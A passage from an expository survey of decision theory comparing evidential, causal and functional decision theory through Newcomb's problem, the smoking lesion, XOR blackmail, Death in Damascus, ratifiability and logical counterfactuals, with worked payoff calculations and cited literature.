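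Suppose smoking is worth 10 and the disease −100, that everyone with the lesion gets the disease, and that 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion. The EDT score is 10 − 80 = −70 for smoking and −20 for abstaining. EDT therefore recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to get good news about a lesion that the person already has or lacks. CDT recommends smoking, which is better by 10 whether or not the person has the lesion. Most people side with CDT here. Smoking really does cause cancer, which is a distraction, so Everitt and colleagues prefer a version in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten.

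The smoking lesion problem has the same causal graph as Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the agent's disposition. Someone who wants to smoke in the first case and one-box in the second must therefore justify this by a difference that the graph does not show, such as the fact that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

*XOR blackmail* tests EDT with a predictor. An agent has heard that termites may have ruined its house, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter that asks for it. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both (the "XOR" in the name). The agent has now received the letter, which explains all this.

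If the agent pays, there are no termites, so EDT assigns paying a value of −1,000. If it refuses, there are termites, so EDT assigns refusing a value of −1,000,000 and recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

The case also complicates the argument from riches. Among agents who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so the payers look wise. Across all agents, however, the payers do worse. If one house in a hundred has termites, agents disposed to refuse lose an average of $10,000. Agents disposed to pay lose just as much to termites, but in the other ninety-nine cases they also get the letter and pay $1,000, which brings their average loss to $10,990. The disposition to pay changes which agents get letters but doesn't prevent termites. In Newcomb's problem everyone faces the boxes,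 so no such selection makes the one-boxers look richer than they are. Frank Arntzenius had earlier given an example of the same general kind, in which he claimed that EDT foreseeably does worse than CDT. In *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), Ahmed and Price argue that his example is incoherent.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have a reply to the smoking lesion. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle", to smoke. A person who is deliberating can feel whether the urge is there. Once they know, the decision itself tells them nothing more about the lesion. In symbols,

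P(lesion | urge, smoke) = P(lesion | urge, do not smoke)

The urge screens off the act from the lesion, so for someone who knows they have the urge, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. The relevant statistics are those for people with the urge, not those for smokers in general. If 80 per cent of people with the urge have the lesion, smoking scores 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining scores −80, so EDT recommends smoking.

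Ellery Eells developed the defence in the early 1980s. Lewis objected that people may not know their own motives. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice, so the choice would still be informative. Eells answered with a version in which the agent keeps updating on its inclinations as it deliberates. Sobel argued that even this version does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and that when EDT does give the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason. Sobel's second point seems fair. Someone who thinks smoking is fine in this scenario probably thinks so because it is harmless there, and would think it just as fine for a person with poor self-knowledge.

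The defence may also commit EDT to two-boxing. If the predictor based its forecast on the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows these, then the choice gives no further evidence about the forecast, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 on EDT as well. Eells regarded this as a merit, since EDT would give the same answer as causal decision theory without mentioning causes.

Whether evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends one box or two depends on what the predictor knows and the agent does not. If the predictor has read only the agent's answers to a questionnaire, an agent that remembers its answers and knows the scoring rule can work out the forecast, so EDT recommends two boxes. The same holds if the predictor knows only the agent's policy and the agent knows that policy too. But if the predictor ran an exact copy of the agent through its whole deliberation, the copy also went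 through the steps still to come for the agent. Even if the agent knows every urge it has felt so far, how it finishes deliberating is still evidence of how the copy finished, so EDT recommends one box. Simon Huttegger reached a similar conclusion in 2023, using a model in which the agent revises its probabilities as it deliberates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that evidential and causal decision theory may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

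XOR blackmail works the same way. An EDT agent that already knows the inclination the predictor relied on gains no evidence by paying, so it refuses. If the predictor instead simulated the agent's deliberation to the end, the agent pays.

So the tickle defence rescues EDT from the smoking lesion but weakens its best-known selling point, that EDT agents end up richer than two-boxers. An EDT agent with enough self-knowledge leaves with $1,000, as two-boxers do. Gallow draws a related contrast from an essay by Reuben Stern. It matters to an evidentialist whether the agent has some way of choosing that the predictor cannot foresee, because EDT then recommends two-boxing in that way, but it makes no difference to a causalist, for whom two-boxing is better by $1,000 regardless.

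### Whether the problem can arise

Some philosophers conclude that there is nothing to decide. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that the paradoxical situation, as intended, "simply cannot occur". José Luis Bermúdez gives a precise version of this view, which thiagovscoelho sets out. A true Newcomb problem must meet five conditions: two-boxing pays more in each state; one-boxing with a full box pays more than two-boxing with an empty one; the states are causally independent of the acts; the states are probabilistically dependent on the acts; and EDT and CDT give conflicting advice.

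Bermúdez adds that the conflict must be visible to the agent, not just to an onlooker. The agent must therefore know its own probabilities and utilities and that it maximises expected utility. But he holds that this self-knowledge is enough for the tickle defence, so the act gives no new evidence, EDT recommends two-boxing, and the conflict disappears.

This deals fairly well with Lewis's worry about hidden motives, but not with the case of the copied deliberation. An agent can know its probabilities, utilities and decision rule and still not know what it will do until it has worked out what they imply, and a predictor may have worked that out first. Bermúdez could reply that an ideal agent works everything out instantly. But such an agent would have no deliberating left to do, so the result would have little bearing on agents that do.

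Isaac Levi rejected the problem for a different reason. He held that an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own acts while deliberating about them. EDT needs these probabilities because P(s | a) is defined as P(s & a) / P(a). Joyce replied that CDT does not need them, and that agents can reasonably have them anyway. In his view, an agent that regards itself as free need not base its beliefs about its own acts on its track record, because its decision is itself evidence about what it will do. Strong correlations between acts and states therefore do not prevent it from making a real decision.

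thiagovscoelho argues that it is irrational to believe oneself in Newcomb's problem at all. To know that the prediction will match the act, one must either know both of them or know of a mechanism that links them. In the former case the agent already knows what it will do. In the latter, either the mechanism bypasses deliberation, so that there is no decision, or it leaves the outcome to deliberation, so that the agent can't know in advance that the prediction will match.

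The last step seems mistaken. Someone who types the same long sum into two identical calculators knows that the displays will match but not what they will show, and each calculator still has to do the sum. Similarly, an agent can know that an exact copy of itself will reach the same decision, even though both decisions depend entirely on deliberation.

Maitzen and Wilson argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that the circumstances meant to define the problem generate a regress that leaves it ill-formed. This seems unlikely to be true of every version. In the small version from Bell and colleagues, the rule for filling the box assigns a definite payoff to each action under each policy, and a programmer could write that rule in a few lines of code.

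Exact copies may be rare outside software, but EDT and CDT can disagree over much weaker correlations. Everitt and colleagues mention that employers do better than chance at judging whether an employee is trustworthy, as do parents at guessing their children's intentions. Gallow's example is a voter who cares only about the result. Going to the polls is evidence that like-minded people are going too, although one more vote will almost certainly not change the result. As Gallow points out, Bermúdez disputes only whether such choices are Newcomb problems, not whether people face them. Bermúdez thinks they are not Newcomb problems because a well-informed voter would get the same advice from both theories.

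## Ratifiable choices and randomised choices

CDT recommends two-boxing however likely the agent thinks it is that the opaque box is full. In some other problems, its recommendation depends on what the agent expects to do. The agent may then find that deciding on an act gives it a reason to choose a different one. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey proposed that a rational decision should be *ratifiable*, meaning that the chosen act still has the highest expected utility by the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it.

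Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives this idea a formal definition. Suppose that the agent will do A, and work out how probable each state of the world then is. Keep those probabilities and compute the expected utility of every available act B:

U(B | A) = Σ P(s | A) · u(B, s)

An option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B, where U(B | A) is the expected utility of doing B given that the agent has decided on A. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, an agent that decides to one-box should be 95 per cent confident that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth 950,000 and switching to both boxes 951,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent that decides to two-box should be only 5 per cent confident that the box is full. Two-boxing is then worth 51,000 and switching to one box 50,000, so two-boxing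 is ratifiable.

Jeffrey wanted the ratifiability test to make EDT recommend two-boxing without mentioning causes. But the test compares acts while holding the state fixed, which makes sense only if the act doesn't influence the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce similarly objected that the motivation for ratifiability is causal, and Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability does not always make EDT agree with CDT.

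For an agent that can randomise, Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. They define two conditions:

- π is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it uses maximises q(a, π).
- π is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it uses have the same q(a, π).

A policy "uses" an action if it takes that action with probability above zero. The weak condition applies only to actions the policy uses, so every deterministic policy meets it.

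In the small version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by 5 under every policy. Any policy that sometimes one-boxes therefore uses an inferior action, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which earns 5. Always one-boxing earns 10 but is only weakly ratifiable. Policies that mix the two actions are neither strongly nor weakly ratifiable, because the actions have unequal value.

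Sometimes the best policy is not even weakly ratifiable. In another example from Bell and colleagues, the second action pays −100(x − ½)², where x is the probability of the first action, and the first action always pays 1 more. The average payoff V(π) is x − 100(x − ½)², which is highest at x = 0.505. The first action is still better by 1 there, but taking it more often would lower the payoff of both actions by more than the agent would gain.

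### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known unstable problem to decision theory in 1978. In it, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already picked a city by predicting where he will be, and the man survives only if he is in the other one.

Let survival be worth 10 and dying 0, and suppose that Death picks each city with the probability that the man's policy gives it. If x is the probability of staying in Damascus, then

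q(Damascus, π) = 10(1 − x)

q(Aleppo, π) = 10x

V(π) = 20x(1 − x)

| x | q(Damascus, π) | q(Aleppo, π) | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A man who is certain to stay earns 0 and would earn 10 by fleeing; likewise, a man who is certain to flee earns 0 and would earn 10 by staying. Neither pure choice is therefore ratifiable. At x = 0.5 both cities are worth 5, so the even mix is strongly ratifiable. It is also the best policy, unlike the ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem.

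Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, meaning a small change in the policy makes only a small change in what follows. They also show that common learning algorithms can settle only on ratifiable policies. The proof assumes that the agent can randomise and that the environment responds only to the probabilities. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option if he cannot randomise.

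### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Some causal decision theorists look for stability in the agent's beliefs about what it will do. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) works through a version in which life is worth $1,000, fleeing costs $1 and Death always predicts correctly. Suppose the agent starts 90 per cent confident that it will stay. It should then be 90 per cent confident that Death will be in Damascus, so under CDT staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899.

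The agent should not flee yet. It knows that it tends to choose whatever looks best, so the calculation is evidence that it will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. It raises its credence in fleeing and calculates again. If it revises gradually and in the right way, it stops when the two options are worth the same. If p is its credence in staying, this happens when 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1, so p = 0.5005.

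Skyrms developed this model of deliberation, and Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) used it to extend CDT to unstable problems. Joyce holds that an agent that has reached the equilibrium may take any of the tied options, while Arntzenius holds that CDT determines only what the agent should believe about its act, not which acts are rational. Whichever city the agent goes to, it will wish it had gone to the other. Arntzenius counts this regret against the rationality of the choice, but Joyce does not.

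Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should end in one option, not a probability for each. Huttegger's model of deliberation reconciled EDT and CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends the model to unstable cases and finds that it gives no resolute answer under a plausible account of what the agent learns about itself.

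The method also applies to problems without a predictor. Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT ignores evidence that an act will go badly, and Joyce discusses one such case, called Murder Lesion, in which someone is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him −30 and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80 per cent shoot, and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot, and all of them hit.

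Before deliberating, the person should give the lesion a probability of 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 and simple CDT recommends it. But two thirds of people who shoot have the lesion, so as the person becomes more confident of shooting, the lesion becomes more probable and the expected value of shooting falls. Deliberation stops when the probability of the lesion reaches 0.25, where shooting and holding fire are both worth 0. If the statistics stay fixed during deliberation, the person is then about 32 per cent confident of shooting. Deliberating this way takes account of Egan's evidence, but on Joyce's view shooting is still permissible, which will not satisfy those who think shooting is plainly a mistake.

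### What randomising achieves

The even mix earns 5 in Damascus only because Death does not know which city the draw will select. If Death knows the random seed, it finds the man every time and every policy earns 0. Soares and Levinstein's agent has this problem if it picks a city by a mental coin flip whose result Death can foresee. It always dies, and almost half the time it has also paid $1 to flee. Randomising is also useless against a predictor that is right with probability p whatever the agent does. Each city, and every mix of the two, is then worth 10(1 − p).

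When the predictor knows the draw, the two definitions of ratifiability can give different results. In the small Newcomb problem with such a predictor, one-boxing has the higher q under every policy, so always one-boxing is strongly ratifiable by the definition that uses q. Under Skyrms's formula, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because the formula holds the contents of the box fixed when comparing the acts.

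In Newcomb's problem, an agent has no reason to randomise against a predictor that knows only its policy, since the best policy is to one-box every time. Nozick's stipulation that the box stays empty for anyone who randomises makes randomising much worse. Always one-boxing still earns 10 and always two-boxing 5, but a mixed policy earns 5 times its probability of two-boxing, so an agent that one-boxes 99 per cent of the time averages 0.05.

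A CDT agent may refuse to pay for a random draw that would help it, even if the draw is unpredictable. In a case from Ahmed, the agent can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free, and survival is worth $1,000. Death foresees everything except the toss of one special coin, which costs $1. Buying the coin gives the agent an even chance of survival, and without it the agent is sure to die. Under CDT, however, at least one of the two cities has an expected value of $500 or more, whatever the agent believes about Death's location. Letting the coin decide has an expected value of only $499 after the $1 price, so the agent does not buy it. Agents who buy the coin average $499, while those who refuse it get nothing. Soares and Levinstein use the case to argue for functional decision theory.

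So far the predictor has been an opponent. But an agent that wants to be trusted may do better if others can predict its random choices. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) describe a case in which Alice is considering an AI system to manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, Alice and the company that sells it gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes all her savings. Alice therefore decides not to use the system.

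Suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn what it will do. The game then has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own) in which the system defects 7 per cent of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

Kovařík and colleagues later studied a similar game in which the simulation reveals only the robot's probabilities of cooperating and betraying. In this game, cooperation earns Alice and the robot's owner, Bob, $20,000 each, betrayal transfers $100,000 from Alice to Bob, and simulation costs Alice $2,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, Alice will trust any robot that cooperates at least five times in six, the rate at which trusting it breaks even. Bob therefore has no reason to supply a more cooperative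 robot. But then Alice cannot recover the $2,000, so she does not simulate, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, for a smaller gain and a smaller possible loss. In the paper's example, she prefers partial trust once the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time. Bob earns less from partial trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation above that rate. In other games, unpredictable random draws make cooperation possible. If Bob must protect his profits with a random password, he will not deal with someone who can foresee the password, but he may deal with someone who knows only how he generates it.

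### Extracting money from CDT agents

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that a CDT agent accepts even though accepting it loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose. She and the buyer both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. For now, the buyer has no way to randomise that the seller cannot predict.

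Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted the first box and the second, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Declining is worth nothing, so the agent buys. But whichever box it buys contains money only when the seller was wrong, so the average result is

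0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT uses the second calculation and declines. Deliberating to an equilibrium doesn't stop a CDT agent from buying. If it becomes equally confident of buying each box, both look worth $0.50, so it still buys one.

In an extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday the buyer can pay $0.20 to avoid receiving the offer on Tuesday. On Monday, a CDT agent expects that it would buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It loses $0.20 for certain, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

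One causalist reply is that a proper CDT agent would be unpredictable. It would have to be completely unpredictable, because a seller who predicts even slightly better than chance can profit by adjusting the prize. At 51 per cent accuracy, she could put $2.02 in the boxes. Few people are that unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by October 2020 and had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost.

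If the buyer has a coin that the seller cannot predict, using it to choose a box earns $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin, since the value of a toss is an average of the values of the two boxes. The seller can also watch for a toss and empty the boxes if she sees one. Tossing then causes a loss, so a CDT buyer chooses a box without tossing, and the original argument applies again.

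Causalists can instead accept the verdict, or say that CDT is not meant for such cases. The second reply is awkward because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which motivated CDT. They have a better answer to the extended version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is, so a loss across two days need not show that either choice was wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in Newcomb's problem an event separates the two points of view, because the agent loses its influence over the box once the predictor has examined it. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The defence also does not help with the single offer, which involves only one choice.

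The remaining option is to change CDT. In one version, the buyer chooses a whole plan on Monday, which avoids the certain loss, but they still buy a box in the single offer. In another, the buyer has several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst. For each box, there is a distribution on which it is probably empty, so the buyer declines. An agent following this version can still two-box in Newcomb's problem. This seems the most promising change for someone who wants to keep two-boxing, although it gives up the assumption that a rational agent has a single probability for each state.

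Requiring a ratifiable choice does not solve the problem either. If the buyer decides on one box, the other is probably full. If it decides to buy neither, both are probably full, so neither decision is ratifiable. Choosing between the boxes at random with equal probability would be ratifiable, but if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to randomise, no option is.

### Whether rational choices must be ratifiable

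Skyrms argues for ratifiability. If an act remains ratifiable up to the moment of choice, and the agent's conditional probabilities change continuously as it deliberates, then the act has the highest causal expected utility when the agent performs it. An agent that aims for a ratifiable act and finds one that stays ratifiable therefore chooses correctly by CDT's standard.

He also shows that self-knowledge is a strong assumption. If an agent knows that it will maximise expected utility on whatever it learns, and knows how it will break ties, it must already be certain that it will do something ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, it must be certain from the start that it will two-box. One-boxing then has probability zero, so the conditional probability EDT would use to evaluate one-boxing is undefined.

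In Skyrms's *Mean Demon* problem, these assumptions contradict each other. The agent picks one of two acts, and a demon that always predicts correctly makes it lose 50 if it picks the first and 100 if it picks the second. The agent would lose nothing if it did what the demon had not predicted, so neither act is ratifiable. Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees this may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected utility, even though it expects to regret it.

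Other problems have too many ratifiable policies. In a coordination game from Bell and colleagues, the agent's partner draws from the same policy as the agent. The agent gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability one third are all strongly ratifiable. These policies earn 2, 1 and two thirds on average, but a rational agent needs a reason beyond ratifiability to pick the first.

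Gallow (2020) and David Barnett (2022) proposed degrees of ratifiability. With two options, A's degree is U(A | A) − U(B | A), which is how much better A is than B on the supposition that the agent chooses A. The agent should choose the option with the higher degree. In the Mean Demon problem, the first act scores −50 and the second −100, so the agent should choose the first. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing −1,000, so the agent should two-box. Jack Spencer (2023) objected that the proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than any other.

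For a one-boxer, the small Newcomb problem is a counterexample to the strong condition, because the only policy that meets the condition earns half as much as the best policy. This will not persuade two-boxers, who already accept that a predictor can reward irrational choices. But two-boxers also need an answer to the unstable problems, and Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued in 2024 that the available solutions are hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

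## Counterfactuals about the output of one's own algorithm

EDT and CDT both evaluate a single physical act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that an agent facing a good predictor is choosing the output of its decision algorithm, which is more general than a single act. If the predictor worked through the agent's reasoning in advance, that reasoning runs twice, and if it is deterministic, it must end the same way both times. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) therefore chooses the output that would have the best results if every run of the algorithm produced it.

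Yudkowsky and Soares, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), open with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. The two decide in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so both twins get $1,000. An FDT agent treats both decisions as the result of the same reasoning, so she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection and cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, but she does so because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will cooperate. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) likewise concludes that any two agents will cooperate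 if they know that they both follow FDT.

FDT is the successor of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. An agent following the older theory also treats its choice as the output of a computation that may run in several places, but it updates on everything it has observed before comparing the possible outputs. FDT omits this update, as does updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent chooses a whole policy before taking any observation into account.

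### Subjunctive dependence and the formula

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between agent and predictor *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6,288 and 1,048. Someone who reads 7,336 on one of them can infer what the other will show, although neither affects the other. If calculators sometimes malfunction, the inference is less certain but still good. It would hold even if aliens had built one of the calculators independently.

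Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator in Paris shows, she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

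This lets FDT treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently, even though their causal graphs have the same shape. The predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision function, whereas the lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a CDT agent distinguishes the two cases if it can bind itself early enough. It would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, because that makes a full box more likely, but it would refuse to commit to abstaining from smoking, because that would not improve its health.

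To calculate these counterfactuals, an FDT agent needs a graph that includes logical facts as well as physical events. In its graph of Newcomb's problem, the top node stands for the output of the agent's decision function, and arrows run from it to the agent's act and to the prediction. The arrows from the act and the prediction to the payoff are the same as in the causal graph. An FDT agent intervenes on the top node, which changes both the act and the prediction, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on the act and leaves the prediction unchanged.

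Write F(x) for the output of the agent's decision function when it has observed x. Then

FDT score of a = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · u(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and "do(F(x) = a)" means setting the output node to a and recalculating everything below it. The agent's model thus contains a variable for the result of the calculation the agent is carrying out. This is not a problem, since the model can include the variable before the agent knows its value.

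FDT also differs from CDT in how it uses observations. After learning x, a CDT agent conditions its probabilities on x, whereas an FDT agent keeps its earlier probabilities and intervenes on a different node, the one for its output given x.

### FDT's verdicts

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, setting the output to one-boxing gives a 0.99 probability that the opaque box is full, and an expected payoff of $990,000. Setting it to two-boxing lowers that probability to 0.01 and the expected payoff to $11,000, so the agent one-boxes. It can then be almost certain that the box is full, but it still has no reason to switch to two-boxing. When it considers two-boxing, it imagines that its decision function returned a different output, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

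In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from the decision function to the lesion, so FDT recommends smoking. In XOR blackmail, an arrow runs from the decision function to the predictor's letter but not to the termites. Paying would change the circumstances in which the letter arrives but would not prevent an infestation, so an FDT agent refuses to pay.

In Death in Damascus, the man no longer has to deliberate towards an equilibrium. In the version where life is worth $1,000, fleeing costs $1 and Death predicts perfectly, the output node has arrows to both the man's location and Death's. He dies whether the output is "stay" or "flee", so he stays and saves the $1. In Ahmed's version, where fleeing is free, he buys the coin whose outcome Death can't foresee, because without it Death would be waiting in whichever city he chose.

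Soares and Levinstein add a third destination to show that FDT can recommend an act that is worse in every causal state. Travel to Aleppo is again free, and climbing Mount Olympus costs the man $1,001. If he dies there, he gets to talk with the gods, which he values at $1,501.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
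| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing has the lowest payoff in every column. In the first two columns, its payoff is 1 lower than that of meeting Death, and in the third it is 500 lower than that of either city. A CDT agent therefore never climbs. It goes to one of the cities and dies there, for a payoff of 0. An FDT agent assumes that Death will be wherever it goes, so it compares 0 for either city with 500 for climbing, and climbs. An EDT agent climbs too.

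FDT gives a different answer from both rivals in the problem known as *Parfit's hitchhiker*. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take the agent to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once the agent is in the city, paying has no further benefit, so a CDT agent keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps it, because once it knows it has arrived, paying only means being $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee this, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

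For an FDT agent, the relevant node is its output on observing that it is in the city. Arrows run from this node to the payment and to the driver's judgement, which determines whether the agent gets there. If death counts as 0, outputting "pay" has an expected value of 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and outputting "refuse" has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so the agent pays. This requires the agent to keep the probabilities it had before it arrived. If it conditioned on having arrived, it would compare $999,000 with $1,000,000 and refuse. FDT one-boxes for the same reason in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent.

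### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

These verdicts depend on what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, which nobody can observe. In *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) imagines a customer suing a robot that guaranteed the shortest route and took an hour to deliver a pizza. The customer claims that another route would have taken 15 minutes, while the robot claims it would have taken six hours. The robot didn't take that route, so neither claim can be checked against what happened. If the robot is deterministic, it is also logically impossible for it to have taken that route.

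FDT relies on counterfactuals about the output of an agent's own decision function. If the function returns "one-box" on a certain input, then "it returns two-box on that input" is mathematically false, like "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337". The usual way to evaluate a counterfactual is to consider the most similar possible worlds where its antecedent is true, but here there are no such worlds. FDT therefore needs a theory of *logical counterfactuals*, claims about what would follow if a computation returned an output that it does not return. Philosophers call counterfactuals with impossible antecedents *counterpossibles*.

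Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks such a theory. Their formula does not supply one, because it takes the graph as given. Judea Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no comparable method for logical arrows.

The choice of graph can change what FDT recommends. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. It would prefer a world without them, but it believes that only a psychopath would press the button, and it wants to live. Soares and Levinstein assume that being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances. The graph then has an arrow from the decision function to psychopathy, and an FDT agent never presses the button. If psychopathy were a brain condition that the decision function does not affect,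 the graph would not have this arrow, and an agent that thought it probably didn't have the condition might press.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent cannot avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if it used a different function. The predictor predicted the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicted that function had predicted the substitute's output instead. That again requires supposing that the original function behaves differently than it does.

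The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal and published his criticisms in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that when mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept everything that follows from it. But everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they would conclude that if their function returned "two-box", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

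Yudkowsky and Soares called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An FDT agent also needs counterfactuals only about how a prediction of its action would change if its output changed. People seem to manage this when they notice that someone is predicting them. This reply is reasonable for an agent that has not yet worked out its own output, but weaker for one that already knows it one-boxes, because that agent must suppose something it knows to be false and still limit what follows from it.

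Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent. After supposing that its function returns "two-box", the agent is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the function returns "one-box". The agent would then be certain of basic arithmetic and also certain that one of its consequences is false, which the laws of probability forbid.

He also asks whether an agent that supposes the function gives a different output for one problem may assume that its outputs for all other problems stay the same. If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

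A related question arises when copies of an agent have slightly different information. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1,000,000. If the agents have the same observations and cannot randomise, they all do the same thing, so none should volunteer. If each agent has a different serial number, the best plan is for exactly one to volunteer, which gives the agents an average of about $999,000. But the outputs for different serial numbers, F(1), F(2) and so on, are separate nodes in the FDT formula. loops believes that agents who intervene on one node at a time would treat the others as independent and never volunteer. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy. That version permits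 the plan, but 1,000 such policies are equally good, and the agents need a shared way to choose one.

### Two readings of "my algorithm"

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents do not need counterpossibles. The phrase "my decision algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way as "the number of planets". The number of planets could have been seven, although the number eight could not have been seven. Likewise, a person's decision algorithm could have returned a different output, because the person could have used a different algorithm. The supposition is impossible only if "my decision algorithm" refers to the same function in every world under consideration.

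On the first reading, an FDT agent considers ordinary possible worlds where it uses an algorithm that returns "two-box". In those worlds, a predictor that examined the agent would have examined that algorithm and left the opaque box empty. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks this reading is enough to produce FDT's verdicts on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent should suppose only that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act.

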